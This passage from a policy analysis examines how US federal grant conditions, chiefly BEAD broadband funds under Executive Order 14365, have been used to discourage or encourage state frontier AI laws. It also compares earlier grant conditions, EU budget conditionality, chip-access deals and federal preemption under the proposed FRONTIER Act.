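States challenging a BEAD condition would have a harder time than the states in the transportation case. The BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. Challenges must go to one federal court, in Washington, D.C., which must uphold the agency's decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

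A state could reply that a decision outside NTIA's powers is not a decision "under" the statute, so the restriction doesn't apply. McGrail warns that the Supreme Court recently kept that argument narrow. Constitutional claims have a better chance, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred them. A state might therefore do best to present its strongest statutory point as a constitutional claim that no state could have agreed to an AI condition, because Congress never gave notice of one.

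Getting the money paid is also difficult. In two interim rulings on canceled federal grants, the Supreme Court indicated that claims for payment probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. Ordinary federal courts can probably still hear challenges to an agency's general guidance. The Congressional Research Service reports that one case has already split along these lines. A state that might lose its broadband money would therefore have reason to challenge the policy before the agency cancels its grant.

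### What a doubtful threat is worth

West Virginia is among the most exposed states. McGrail puts its share of the leftover money at about 2.8% of a $20.4 billion budget, or roughly $570 million.

| Condition | Money at risk | Share of the state's budget | The same share of West Virginia's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age (*Dole*) | 5% of certain highway grants | Under 0.5% | Under $102 million |
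| State AI laws (BEAD) | Money not needed for networks | About 2.8% | About $570 million |
| Medicaid expansion (*NFIB*) | All federal Medicaid money | Over 10% | Over $2 billion |

West Virginia's share is more than five times South Dakota's and less than a third of the share in *NFIB*. But highway and Medicaid money arrives every year, and the state would receive the broadband money only once. Spread over four years, it comes to about 0.7% of the budget a year, much closer to the share in *Dole*.

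Now suppose West Virginia's lawyers expect to win and put the chance of losing the money for good at 30%. The expected loss is 0.3 × $570 million, or $171 million, which is about $95 for each of the state's roughly 1.8 million residents. Even if the state wins, receiving the $570 million three years late would cost it about $78 million at a 5% discount rate. Adding a 70% chance of that outcome raises the expected cost of keeping the AI law to about $225 million.

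The legislature has to compare this with what the law would achieve. A frontier law in West Virginia might add little, because developers that sell nationally already have to comply with California's. If legislators valued the law at $50 million, a 9% chance of losing the money would be enough to make them drop it, even before counting delay. So a condition that would probably fail in court can still change state law. Bullock makes the same point without the numbers, and regards the funding provisions as the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. The order also directs every federal agency to look for discretionary grants it could withhold in the same way. Discretionary grants total more than $250 billion a year, although Bullock expects that agencies could not lawfully withhold most of them for this purpose.

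### Six choices for a drafter

Attaching a condition to new money is legally safer than attaching it to existing money, because a state that refuses is no worse off than before. Threatening existing money puts more pressure on a state that has already budgeted for it. Such threats can be valid, but they need to be small and closely related to the program. The Supreme Court upheld the drinking-age law, which threatened existing highway money without offering any new money. In June 2025, Congress considered a hybrid for its proposed pause on state AI regulation. In the final drafts, a state would have put its existing BEAD broadband money at risk only by accepting part of a new $500 million fund.

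A state could pass a law to collect a one-off grant and repeal it the following year, whereas annual payments give it a continuing reason to keep the law. But a state also comes to depend on the money, and *NFIB* makes it risky to add a new kind of requirement later, so Congress should write the full terms into the statute at the start.

Withholding a percentage of a grant is easier to defend than withholding all of it, and does less damage. If a state loses all its money for protecting water systems because it has no frontier AI law, its residents are less safe from both water system threats and AI risks.

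**Who judges compliance**

Under the executive order, the Commerce Department decides which state laws are "onerous". That standard is so vague that an administration can bargain with each state, and the next administration can reverse every decision. A checklist in the statute and proper court review both leave less room for this. The disability law in *Pennhurst* let a state appeal a funding cut to a federal appeals court, which is far more review than BEAD offers.

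**Notice and cure.** Agencies often begin with a warning and a chance to correct the problem. A 90-day period might suit an accounting error, but a state can't pass a required statute while its legislature is out of session, and Texas holds regular sessions only every other year. The cure period should therefore include one full regular session.

**Recovering money.** An agency can withhold the next payment more easily than it can recover the last one, which the state may have spent. If Congress wants to allow recovery, it has to say so clearly in the statute, because the clear-notice rule covers penalties as well as duties. Congress could limit repayment to the period after a state repeals its law.

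### A condition that requires a safety floor

A drafter could use the same tool to spread frontier rules. Suppose Congress created a five-year program of $400 million a year to help states prepare for AI-enabled attacks on power, water and hospitals, and to staff the offices that receive incident reports. The statute could set these terms:

- Every state gets 80% of its share without any AI condition.
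- The other 20% goes to states whose law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. States may be stricter.
- The statute defines each term, and the federal agency cannot add requirements.
- The state's attorney general certifies compliance each year. The agency can dispute the certificate only on grounds listed in the statute, and the state can appeal to a federal court.
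- A state that falls short has until the end of its next regular session to fix its law. After that it loses the conditional 20% until it complies.

This condition should pass the *Dole* tests fairly comfortably. The money is new, the amounts are small and the terms are in the statute. The condition also relates to the spending, because incident reports would help the funded offices decide what to prepare for.

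The fourth test is the riskiest. A developer might argue that a requirement to publish a safety framework compels speech and violates the First Amendment. If a court agreed, Congress would be paying states to pass an unconstitutional law. Letting developers file the framework confidentially would reduce that risk, but it would also reduce public scrutiny. Congress could also remove any dormant Commerce Clause objection by expressly consenting to these state laws.

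Of the laws already enacted, only Illinois's would qualify, and not fully until 2028. If Congress lowered the floor to California's level, three states would qualify immediately, but it would be paying them for what they already do.

Conditional funding also has the least influence on the states where it would matter most. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed in the 2025 debate that small conservative states need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to give it up. The threat of withholding that money is therefore better suited to keeping frontier laws from spreading than to removing existing ones. Similarly, the safety grant might win over West Virginia, where a new law adds little coverage, but fail to persuade a large state that objects to AI regulation. The grant would still be useful for adding enforcers and making repeal more expensive.

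### Budget conditions in the European Union

The EU has less need to use funding to get laws passed, because it can direct member states to pass them, and the AI Act applies in all member states without further legislation. Its main budget conditionality law, Regulation 2020/2092, lets it withhold money only when a member state breaches the rule of law in a way that damages the EU's budget or seriously risks doing so. In February 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the regulation against a challenge by Hungary and Poland, but required a genuine link between the breach and the budget.

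This relatedness requirement is stricter than the American one. A government that left its AI regulator without staff might breach the AI Act, and the European Commission could take it to court. But the Commission could use the budget regulation only if the failure also put EU money at risk.

The procedure also differs. The Commission notifies the government, gives it one to three months to respond, and then proposes measures. The other governments decide by qualified majority in the Council. There is no coercion limit based on a share of the national budget, but the measures have to be proportionate, and the government generally has to keep paying the people and organizations the EU money was meant for.

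In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary, 55% of the commitments under three programs, over corruption and public procurement. Hungary could recover the money by making reforms, but only for a limited time, and it permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024. A deadline like this avoids having to claw back money that a government has already spent, and stops the government from waiting indefinitely for a friendlier Council.

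### Chips as the benefit between countries

Countries with no common budget need to offer something other than money. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would offer access to advanced chips, with a new International AI Agency handling certification. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, giving countries a reason to join besides the threat of losing chip supplies. Belfield would start with a registry that gives every chip a unique identifier, then add random audits and on-chip security features, and only later make supply depend on the agency's safeguards.

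Making chip access conditional on AI rules resembles attaching those rules to a recurring grant of new money. An exporter can refuse future shipments but can't easily take back chips it has already delivered, so a country could stockpile chips before repealing its rules. The exporter regains some influence as newer chips come out, because a developer restricted to old ones gradually falls behind.

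The American rules on coercion and notice protect US states, not foreign governments. An importing country would have only the protections it negotiated, and without an agency like Belfield's, the US government alone would judge compliance and could change the terms at short notice. The exporter also loses sales when it refuses chips, and may push the customer toward another supplier. A government that mainly wants the chips has a strong incentive to pass a copy of a frontier law and never enforce it, so the certifier would need to inspect enforcement as well as the text.

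## What states did when money was at stake

The American effort to use broadband money against state AI laws began in June 2025, so there are about 18 months of state decisions to examine.

### The moratorium that Congress dropped

House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd rule limits it to spending and revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *House Dems Don’t Want BEAD Money Conditioned on AI Moratorium* (2025) describes how Senator Ted Cruz tried to satisfy that rule by attaching the ban to BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program. States that agreed not to enforce their AI laws could share $500 million in new BEAD money.

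Accepting the new money would have put far more at risk than a state stood to gain. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) found that one clause applied the moratorium only to new money, but another let the Commerce Department also withdraw old grants from a state that broke it. A state that took a small part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could therefore have lost its whole BEAD allocation. Nationally, the old money was 85 times the new. Refusing the new money also carried some risk, because if Commerce withdrew a state's older grant for poor performance, it could pay that money out again only to states that complied with the moratorium. Bullock and Arnold also thought companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its AI laws, even if the Commerce secretary was lenient.

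The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but that margin probably overstates the opposition. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that a softer version by Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn had been gaining support until Blackburn backed out and sided with the Democrats. After that, supporters had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to lose.

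### Executive Order 14365 and a year without guidance

President Trump then tried to use the money without Congress. His December 2025 order, Executive Order 14365, gave Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and publish its notice on leftover BEAD money. It also directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states. For other discretionary grants, the order lets a state keep both its AI law and the money if it signs a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026).

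The BEAD notice was due on March 11, 2026, but NTIA, the agency that runs BEAD, postponed it five days beforehand (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). That month NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the restriction would target "a handful of states" and laws that directly affect AI development. Frontier laws fit that description, but Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026) does not report that Donilon named any. On June 30 NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the notice (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026).

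In September NTIA released rules for spending part of the money on connecting homes and businesses that the program had missed. It left the AI question for later guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The agency wants to know what the new round will cost before it decides on other uses, and the round could last until about June 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) cites an outside estimate that the round will cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave only about $12 billion to $15 billion of the $21 billion to withhold from states.

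Six senators from both parties asked for the missing guidance on September 30. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) gives the example of New Hampshire, which received $18.6 million for networks and has nearly $200 million pending. *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers* (Bamer) reports that in late November Nebraska still had only about $57 million of its original $405 million and did not know whether it would get the rest.

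Nearly a year after the order, Commerce has not told any state that its AI law will cost it broadband money. A state that drops an AI bill also cannot be sure of getting the money, because one senator has introduced a bill to return the whole $21 billion to the Treasury. In the West Virginia example, a 40% chance that the $570 million never arrives, whatever the state does, would cut the expected financial gain from dropping the law by 40%.

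### How the states responded

| State | Proposal | Federal pressure on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Safety and child protection plans from frontier developers | White House memo | No final vote |
| Tennessee | Duties on frontier developers and chatbots | White House phone call | Frontier duties removed, then the Senate bill died |
| Nebraska | Transparency duties like California's | White House talks with legislators | Narrowed to chatbots |
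| Florida | AI limits backed by the governor | White House contact with the House speaker | Stalled in the House |
| Missouri | Liability for harm caused by AI | Fear of losing $900 million, then White House talks | Stalled and revised, then passed the Senate |
| Colorado | AI discrimination law of 2024 | Lawsuits; the order criticized the law by name | Replaced with a weaker law |
| Illinois | Frontier duties and yearly audits | The order's general threat | Enacted |
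| Connecticut | A broad AI bill and a law on AI-driven pricing | The order's general threat | Pricing law enacted; broad bill passed the Senate |

The best evidence that money mattered comes from Missouri. A bill by Republican Senator Joe Nicola would have made a person or company, never the AI system itself, liable for harm an AI system causes. Fellow Republicans held it up in the spring of 2026, and one of them, Jamie Burger, read Trump's whole executive order aloud on the Senate floor. Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026) quotes Nicola as saying the broadband money was the main source of opposition. His opponents had other reasons too. Burger doubted that a state could regulate something that crosses state lines, and another senator worried about innovation. But they represented rural districts, and the $900 million at stake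 was more than the $814 million Missouri planned to spend on the networks themselves.

Nicola then called the White House, where an official told him that the bill was too broad and some penalties "a bit steep". *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was on the 11th version by April 10. Leader Publications reports that the Senate later passed the bill by 20 votes to 10, although NTIA still had not said whether the bill would cost Missouri any money. The threat delayed the bill and probably helped soften it, but did not stop it in the Senate. If Donilon described the target accurately, a general liability law like this one may never have been at risk, but the vague word "onerous" made the threat broader than the policy behind it.

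Tennessee shows the effect of lobbying more clearly than the effect of money. In March Senator Ken Yager, another Republican, was promoting a bill that covered frontier developers as well as chatbots. On April 7 he told a committee that the White House had called that morning, and he offered an amendment that removed the duties on frontier developers. He said "only chatbots" remained, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Yager did not mention broadband money. NetChoice, a technology industry group, had also lobbied against the frontier duties. The bill still failed, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead on April 24. Tennessee's legislature passed a separate chatbot safety act with no votes against it.

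Utah's bill, HB 286, is weaker evidence than most accounts suggest. The House set it aside on February 5, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The memo in which the White House told Utah the bill was "unfixable", *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is dated February 12. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reverses that order, reporting that the House set the bill aside a few days after the memo. The memo can't have caused that decision, although officials may have lobbied privately beforehand, and it may explain why the bill never came back. The memo's only sentence of argument does not mention money.

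Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that Louisiana legislators pulled or stopped work on four AI bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills. This again looks like White House lobbying through a friendly governor. It may have worked partly because everyone involved knew money was at stake.

If federal pressure influenced Colorado at all, it did so through litigation. The state's 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court against it, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)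 notes that no court had ruled by then. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no sign that the White House had yet taken a state to court, which is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's reported action against Colorado. But a working group was already renegotiating the act before Trump signed his order. One member, the head of Colorado's chamber of commerce, told Roll Call in February that the group was paying little attention to the order. Colorado would probably have weakened the law without federal pressure, though the lawsuits may have affected how far and how fast it did so.

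Illinois had good reason to worry about its broadband money. By May 2026 NTIA had approved the main broadband plan of every state except Illinois and California, so Illinois had much more than its leftover share outstanding. Its legislature still passed the strictest frontier AI law in the country almost unanimously, with Republican votes. When asked about Trump's threat, the sponsor told the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent". The Connecticut Senate passed a bill on chatbots, hiring software and frontier AI oversight, which AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) describes as narrower than the state's earlier attempts.

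Party loyalty explains some of this. The legislatures that gave way on frontier duties are Republican, as is the president. But the sponsors in Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska and Missouri were Republicans too. In Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, chatbot bills kept moving while the frontier duties stalled. The president had promised in the order to leave child safety laws alone, so legislators would have made that choice whether they feared losing the money or wanted to please the White House.

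### The national count

Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, against 121 a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell proportionally more, from 39 to 29. The legislative calendar, rather than federal policy, could account for up to four of the ten missing states, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even years.

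If money were driving the decisions, states with more of it at stake should have been less likely to pass an AI law. States that had passed one had an average BEAD allocation of $742 million, compared with $921 million for the others, but the second group included California only because its session runs late. Counting California among the states with a law, which its September laws justify, narrows the gap to about $780 million against $874 million. (Babwah Brennen prints these two figures the wrong way round.) All these figures are total allocations, and the order puts only the leftover part at risk. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

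A better test would compare states that faced the threat with similar states that didn't, but every state came under the order on the same day. The states with large leftover sums also tend to be rural and Republican, so they would have been more open to the White House's requests even without the threat. A count of enacted laws also leaves out the bills that legislators decided not to file.

### California takes the money and disputes the terms

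In 2025, California Assemblymember Tasha Boerner proposed a bill requiring internet providers to offer low-cost plans to low-income households. *Whodunit Brewing in California*, published by Community Networks, reports that she dropped it after NTIA confirmed in a call that regulating prices would disqualify the state from $1.86 billion in federal broadband funding. This is a clearer case of money changing what a state did than any in the AI record, because the agency gave a direct answer about a specific kind of law and a Democratic legislator with no wish to help the administration gave way within weeks.

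California was less compliant a year later. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state accepted $1.4 billion for broadband on November 3, 2026, but disputed the conditions, which concern telephone and internet rules, not AI. Condition 50 of the grant stops a state from enforcing certain laws on prices, service terms and net neutrality (the requirement that providers treat all lawful internet traffic equally) against companies that take the money. *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) says the restriction can cover those companies' service outside the areas the grant pays for.

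John Reynolds, president of California's utilities commission, sent NTIA a letter with the acceptance, arguing that unlawful conditions could not bind the commission, that Condition 50 was vague, and that the commission had no power to stop other state bodies from enforcing California law. UA.News' *California accepts $1.42bn while preserving net neutrality laws*, which retells a report by Ars Technica, adds that California will not sign contracts with providers until the dispute is settled, and may sue. NTIA replied that the grant agreement is the complete contract and that the letter is not part of it. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported that the agency had not changed its position two days later.

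California has in effect tried to write itself an opt-out that the other party does not recognize. The vagueness argument fits the clear-notice test well, but California can hardly claim surprise, because it read the terms and complained about them before signing. Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick had urged the state to sue before accepting. Waiting lets the state avoid choosing between its laws and its money, but it also causes delays for about 270,000 homes and businesses.

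A state that wants to keep a frontier AI law could copy this approach if NTIA ever issues its AI notice. The approach would be better suited to a rich state with a large legal department than to West Virginia.

### Four older conditions

| Condition | Pressure on states | States outside at the first deadline | Time to full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age of 21 (1984) | Loss of 5%, then 10%, of certain highway money | Fewer than ten, in October 1986 | 4 years |
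| Blood-alcohol limit of 0.08% (2000) | Loss of 2% of certain highway money, rising to 8% | Five, in October 2003 | Just under 5 years |
| Medicaid expansion (optional from 2012) | Federal government pays 90% to 100% of the cost | 26, in January 2014 | Not complete: ten states were still outside at the end of 2025 |
| REAL ID (2005) | Federal agencies refuse the state's driver's licenses | All 50, in May 2008 | 15 years for states to comply, 20 until airports enforced it |

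**The drinking age.** Just under half the states already had a drinking age of 21 in July 1984, when a federal act threatened to withhold highway money from states that did not. Most of the others changed their laws before they lost any money. States that complied late could recover money withheld up to September 30, 1988, but not money withheld after that, which gave them a final date to aim for. Wyoming was the last state to raise its age, on July 1, 1988. Puerto Rico never did, and gives up part of its highway money every year. Louisiana complied on paper in 1987 by banning people under 21 from buying alcohol, but for years it did not penalize bars for selling it to them.

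*Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (Miron and Tetelbaum, 2009) found that the apparent reduction in traffic deaths from raising the drinking age came from states that had raised it before the federal threat. It found little or no effect in the states that acted under pressure. Other economists attribute larger benefits to the higher drinking age, but the result is a warning for anyone who plans to use money to get laws passed, because a state that passes a law for the money may not put much effort into it.

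**The blood-alcohol limit.** This is the most useful of the four records because Congress tried first a reward and then a penalty for the same law. In 1998 it offered $500 million over six years to states that outlawed driving with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08%. Fifteen states had such a law at the time, and 18 had one two years later. In October 2000 Congress added a penalty that would start in October 2003, and 27 more states adopted the limit before the penalty began. In Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin the new limit took effect on September 30, 2003, one day before the first penalty. That timing is hard to explain by anything except the money. The last state, Minnesota, followed in August 2005.

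Some of the 27 states would no doubt have acted anyway, since campaigners against drunk driving had been pressing them for years. It is less clear that the laws saved lives than that the penalty led states to adopt them. Dee (2001) estimated that the laws cut traffic deaths by about 7%, while Freeman (2007), with more years of data, found no effect.

**Medicaid.** After *NFIB* made the expansion optional, 24 states adopted it on the first day, January 1, 2014. The federal government paid the full cost of the newly covered people for three years, and its share never fell below 90%. Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2021) estimated that expansion cut annual deaths among low-income people aged 55 to 64 by about 9%. Many Republican legislatures still refused, because the expansion was central to a law their party had promised to repeal. In seven states, voters overruled their politicians by ballot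 measure. Congress added a temporary bonus for late adopters in 2021, and North Carolina's legislature voted to expand in 2023, but ten states still had not.

The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal security standards for driver's licenses. If a state ignored them, the penalty fell on its residents, who would be unable to use their licenses to board a plane, instead of on the state budget. Governors and state legislators estimated that the standards would cost states $11 billion over five years, and Congress paid for only a small part of it. About half the states passed laws or resolutions against the act. The Department of Homeland Security could not realistically stop the residents of so many states from flying, so it repeatedly granted extensions. Airports began to enforce the rule in May 2025, but travelers without a compliant license could usually still fly after extra checks.

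### What made the conditions work

The Medicaid offer was many times larger than either highway penalty, but states accepted it much more slowly. This seems to be because the highway penalties took away money that states already expected, and because neither the drinking age nor the blood-alcohol limit had become a test of party loyalty. Drafters who tie frontier AI rules to money should therefore try to do so while the subject still has sponsors in both parties, as it did in 2026.

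The penalty was more certain under the highway laws than under REAL ID. The highway acts set the date and the percentage of funding a state would lose, and the transportation secretary could not waive the loss. With REAL ID, the states that waited for an extension were right to wait. The AI order's penalty has also been uncertain from the start, and each missed date gives a state more reason to legislate and see what happens. But the uncertainty did slow the bill in Missouri, where legislators could not check whether it put federal money at risk.

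A clear test also helps both sides. Anyone can read a statute and see whether it sets the drinking age at 21, but not whether it is "onerous". Boerner's price bill failed quickly because NTIA could give a yes-or-no answer. Louisiana's loophole shows the limit of such a test, which checks a law's wording but not whether anyone obeys it.

Changing the drinking age costs a state government very little, apart from some lost alcohol tax. REAL ID required new computer systems and staff, and Medicaid expansion requires a state to pay 10% of a large expense permanently. The cost of a frontier AI law is closer to that of changing the drinking age, especially where developers pay for the law's administration, as they do in New York and Illinois.

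The White House's condition is also easier to meet, because most states can comply by doing nothing, and two or three worried senators can be enough to hold up a bill. If a condition required a frontier law, a state would have to pass a bill through both chambers and get the governor's signature. It is therefore risky to infer from Missouri or Tennessee that money could spread frontier rules as easily as it can discourage them. The threat has also had less success against laws already in force. California, New York and Illinois have all kept their frontier laws.

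The reward that Congress offered in 1998 for adopting a blood-alcohol limit averaged about $83 million a year across the country, and in two years it brought in three states. The safety grant described earlier would make a fifth of its $400 million a year depend on a frontier law. That is $80 million, which is worth far less than the 1998 reward after inflation. Judging by that record, the grant by itself would probably win over a few states that were already close to acting. To bring in most of the others within five years, Congress would probably also have to do what it did in 2000 and set a date, about three years away, from which states without the law would automatically lose a small part of the money they already receive.

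## Dividing authority between a federal government and its states

Congress can also regulate frontier developers directly, without paying states to do it. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but Congress chooses how much state law to displace and whether states may set stricter rules.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is express when a statute describes the state laws it displaces, and implied when a court infers the displacement from the rest of the statute. A court may find that Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left states no room to add their own rules, as with the safety of nuclear power plants. It may also find that a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

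Obstruction is the hardest of these to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that blamed Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and a duty to install airbags would have removed that choice. Honda won even though the federal statute expressly preserved liability under state common law. A general clause preserving state law may therefore not save a stricter state rule.

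A federal law sets a floor if it lets states adopt stricter rules and a ceiling if it doesn't. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, a state could shorten that to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. A state deadline of 15 days would make little difference either way, because the company would already have to report sooner, so the dispute is almost entirely about stricter state laws.

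A federal agency can sometimes displace state law too, but only if Congress has given it the power to do so. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC seems to have the better argument, since a policy statement is not binding and Congress has not enacted a regulatory scheme for AI.

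### Why Congress cannot give states orders

In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. By the same reasoning, Congress could not make New York's new AI office process federal incident reports, or make California's attorney general enforce a federal AI act.

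*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the rule to prohibitions. The case concerned a 1992 act that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one.

Congress can still preempt state law through clauses worded as orders to states, as many are, because the Court judges a clause by its effect more than its wording. A valid clause must rest on one of Congress's own powers, such as its power over interstate commerce, and it must regulate private parties. The law that deregulated airlines, for example, forbids states to control fares, but in effect it gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. The betting law gave private parties no such right and placed no duty on them. A clause that frees AI developers from state audit duties should therefore pass the test, while a bare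 instruction to legislatures not to pass AI bills would probably fail.

Congress may also let a state choose between regulating to a federal standard and leaving regulation to a federal agency. Federal air pollution and workplace safety laws both rely on this choice.

### What states can do while Congress is silent

With no federal statute on frontier AI in force, the dormant Commerce Clause is one of the main constitutional limits on state AI laws. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it easier for states to satisfy. California bans the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, although nearly all its pork comes from other states. Producers complained that California was in effect regulating farms in the Midwest. All nine justices refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state, and a 5–4 majority rejected the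 challenge. But most of the justices kept an older test, under which a court can strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

*Ross* supports New York's law more than California's. The RAISE Act has a territorial limit like that of the pork rule in *Ross*, which covers only meat sold in California. SB 53 has no such limit, and the Court in *Ross* did not approve of a state directly regulating dealings between outsiders who have no connection with it.

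In an earlier case about pigs, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court unanimously ruled against California, which had barred slaughterhouses from butchering, or selling meat from, animals that could not walk. The state lost because federal meat inspection law expressly forbids states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that its ban on sales did not regulate those operations, but the Court found that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. The producers in *Ross* had no such federal statute to rely on.

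### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties that start at this tier |
|---|---|---|
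| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model at release; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Licensed verifier that judges whether safety measures are adequate and reports at least every six months |

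The framework and audit duties apply only to a company that meets both the revenue and spending tests, which cover its whole corporate group. The startup without sales described earlier would therefore still escape those duties, but it would have to report incidents, which the June draft would not have required of it. Those reports would be more useful than reports under the state laws, because theft of a model's weights counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt.

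A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum standards for safety frameworks. That official could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The ban on lowering them is strange, because better algorithms already make compute thresholds less effective.

Unlike the state laws, the top tier sets a standard for the outcome. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. However, the fines apply to a company that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its reports, and the bill contains no clear duty to fix what the verifier finds. The verifier must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, but a serious problem that is not yet imminent could go unfixed.

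The secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

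Federal officials, including the president, could use only these powers to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have somewhat limited the June order against Anthropic, though less than it first appears. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so an order that lasted 18 days might never reach a judge. An official could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as diversion of the model to foreign military intelligence.

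A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and could then sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or for an injunction. The state would normally have to notify the federal government before suing. If the US attorney general had already sued over the same violations, the state could not. If the federal suit came later, the state's case would pause and resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient administration might therefore be able to block a strong state case by filing its own suit and settling it cheaply, if courts treated the settlement as binding.

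This arrangement satisfies *Printz* because no state has to take part. If the attorney general of a state such as Utah did not opt in, developers there would still have the same duties, and another state's attorney general could sue them. There are so few frontier developers that three or four well-staffed offices might be enough to enforce the rules. However, states could not enforce emergency orders.

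### Three versions of the preemption clause

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft would have barred states for three years from establishing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant everything a developer does before deployment, from choosing training objectives to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated what happened after deployment, and they would have kept their generally applicable laws. The federal transparency and audit duties would have expired along with the ban unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

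That wording reached well beyond frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice, as they did in *Harris*, and not just its stated subject. Under that approach, the draft would have displaced Texas's ban on developing AI systems in order to produce child sexual abuse material. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's own office said the draft would also displace a California law on disclosing training data.

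The sponsors narrowed the clause after seven weeks of comments. Section 9 of the July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It does not affect generally applicable laws, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for minors, or states' own purchasing. State whistleblower protections should also remain in force, because they fall outside the three areas.

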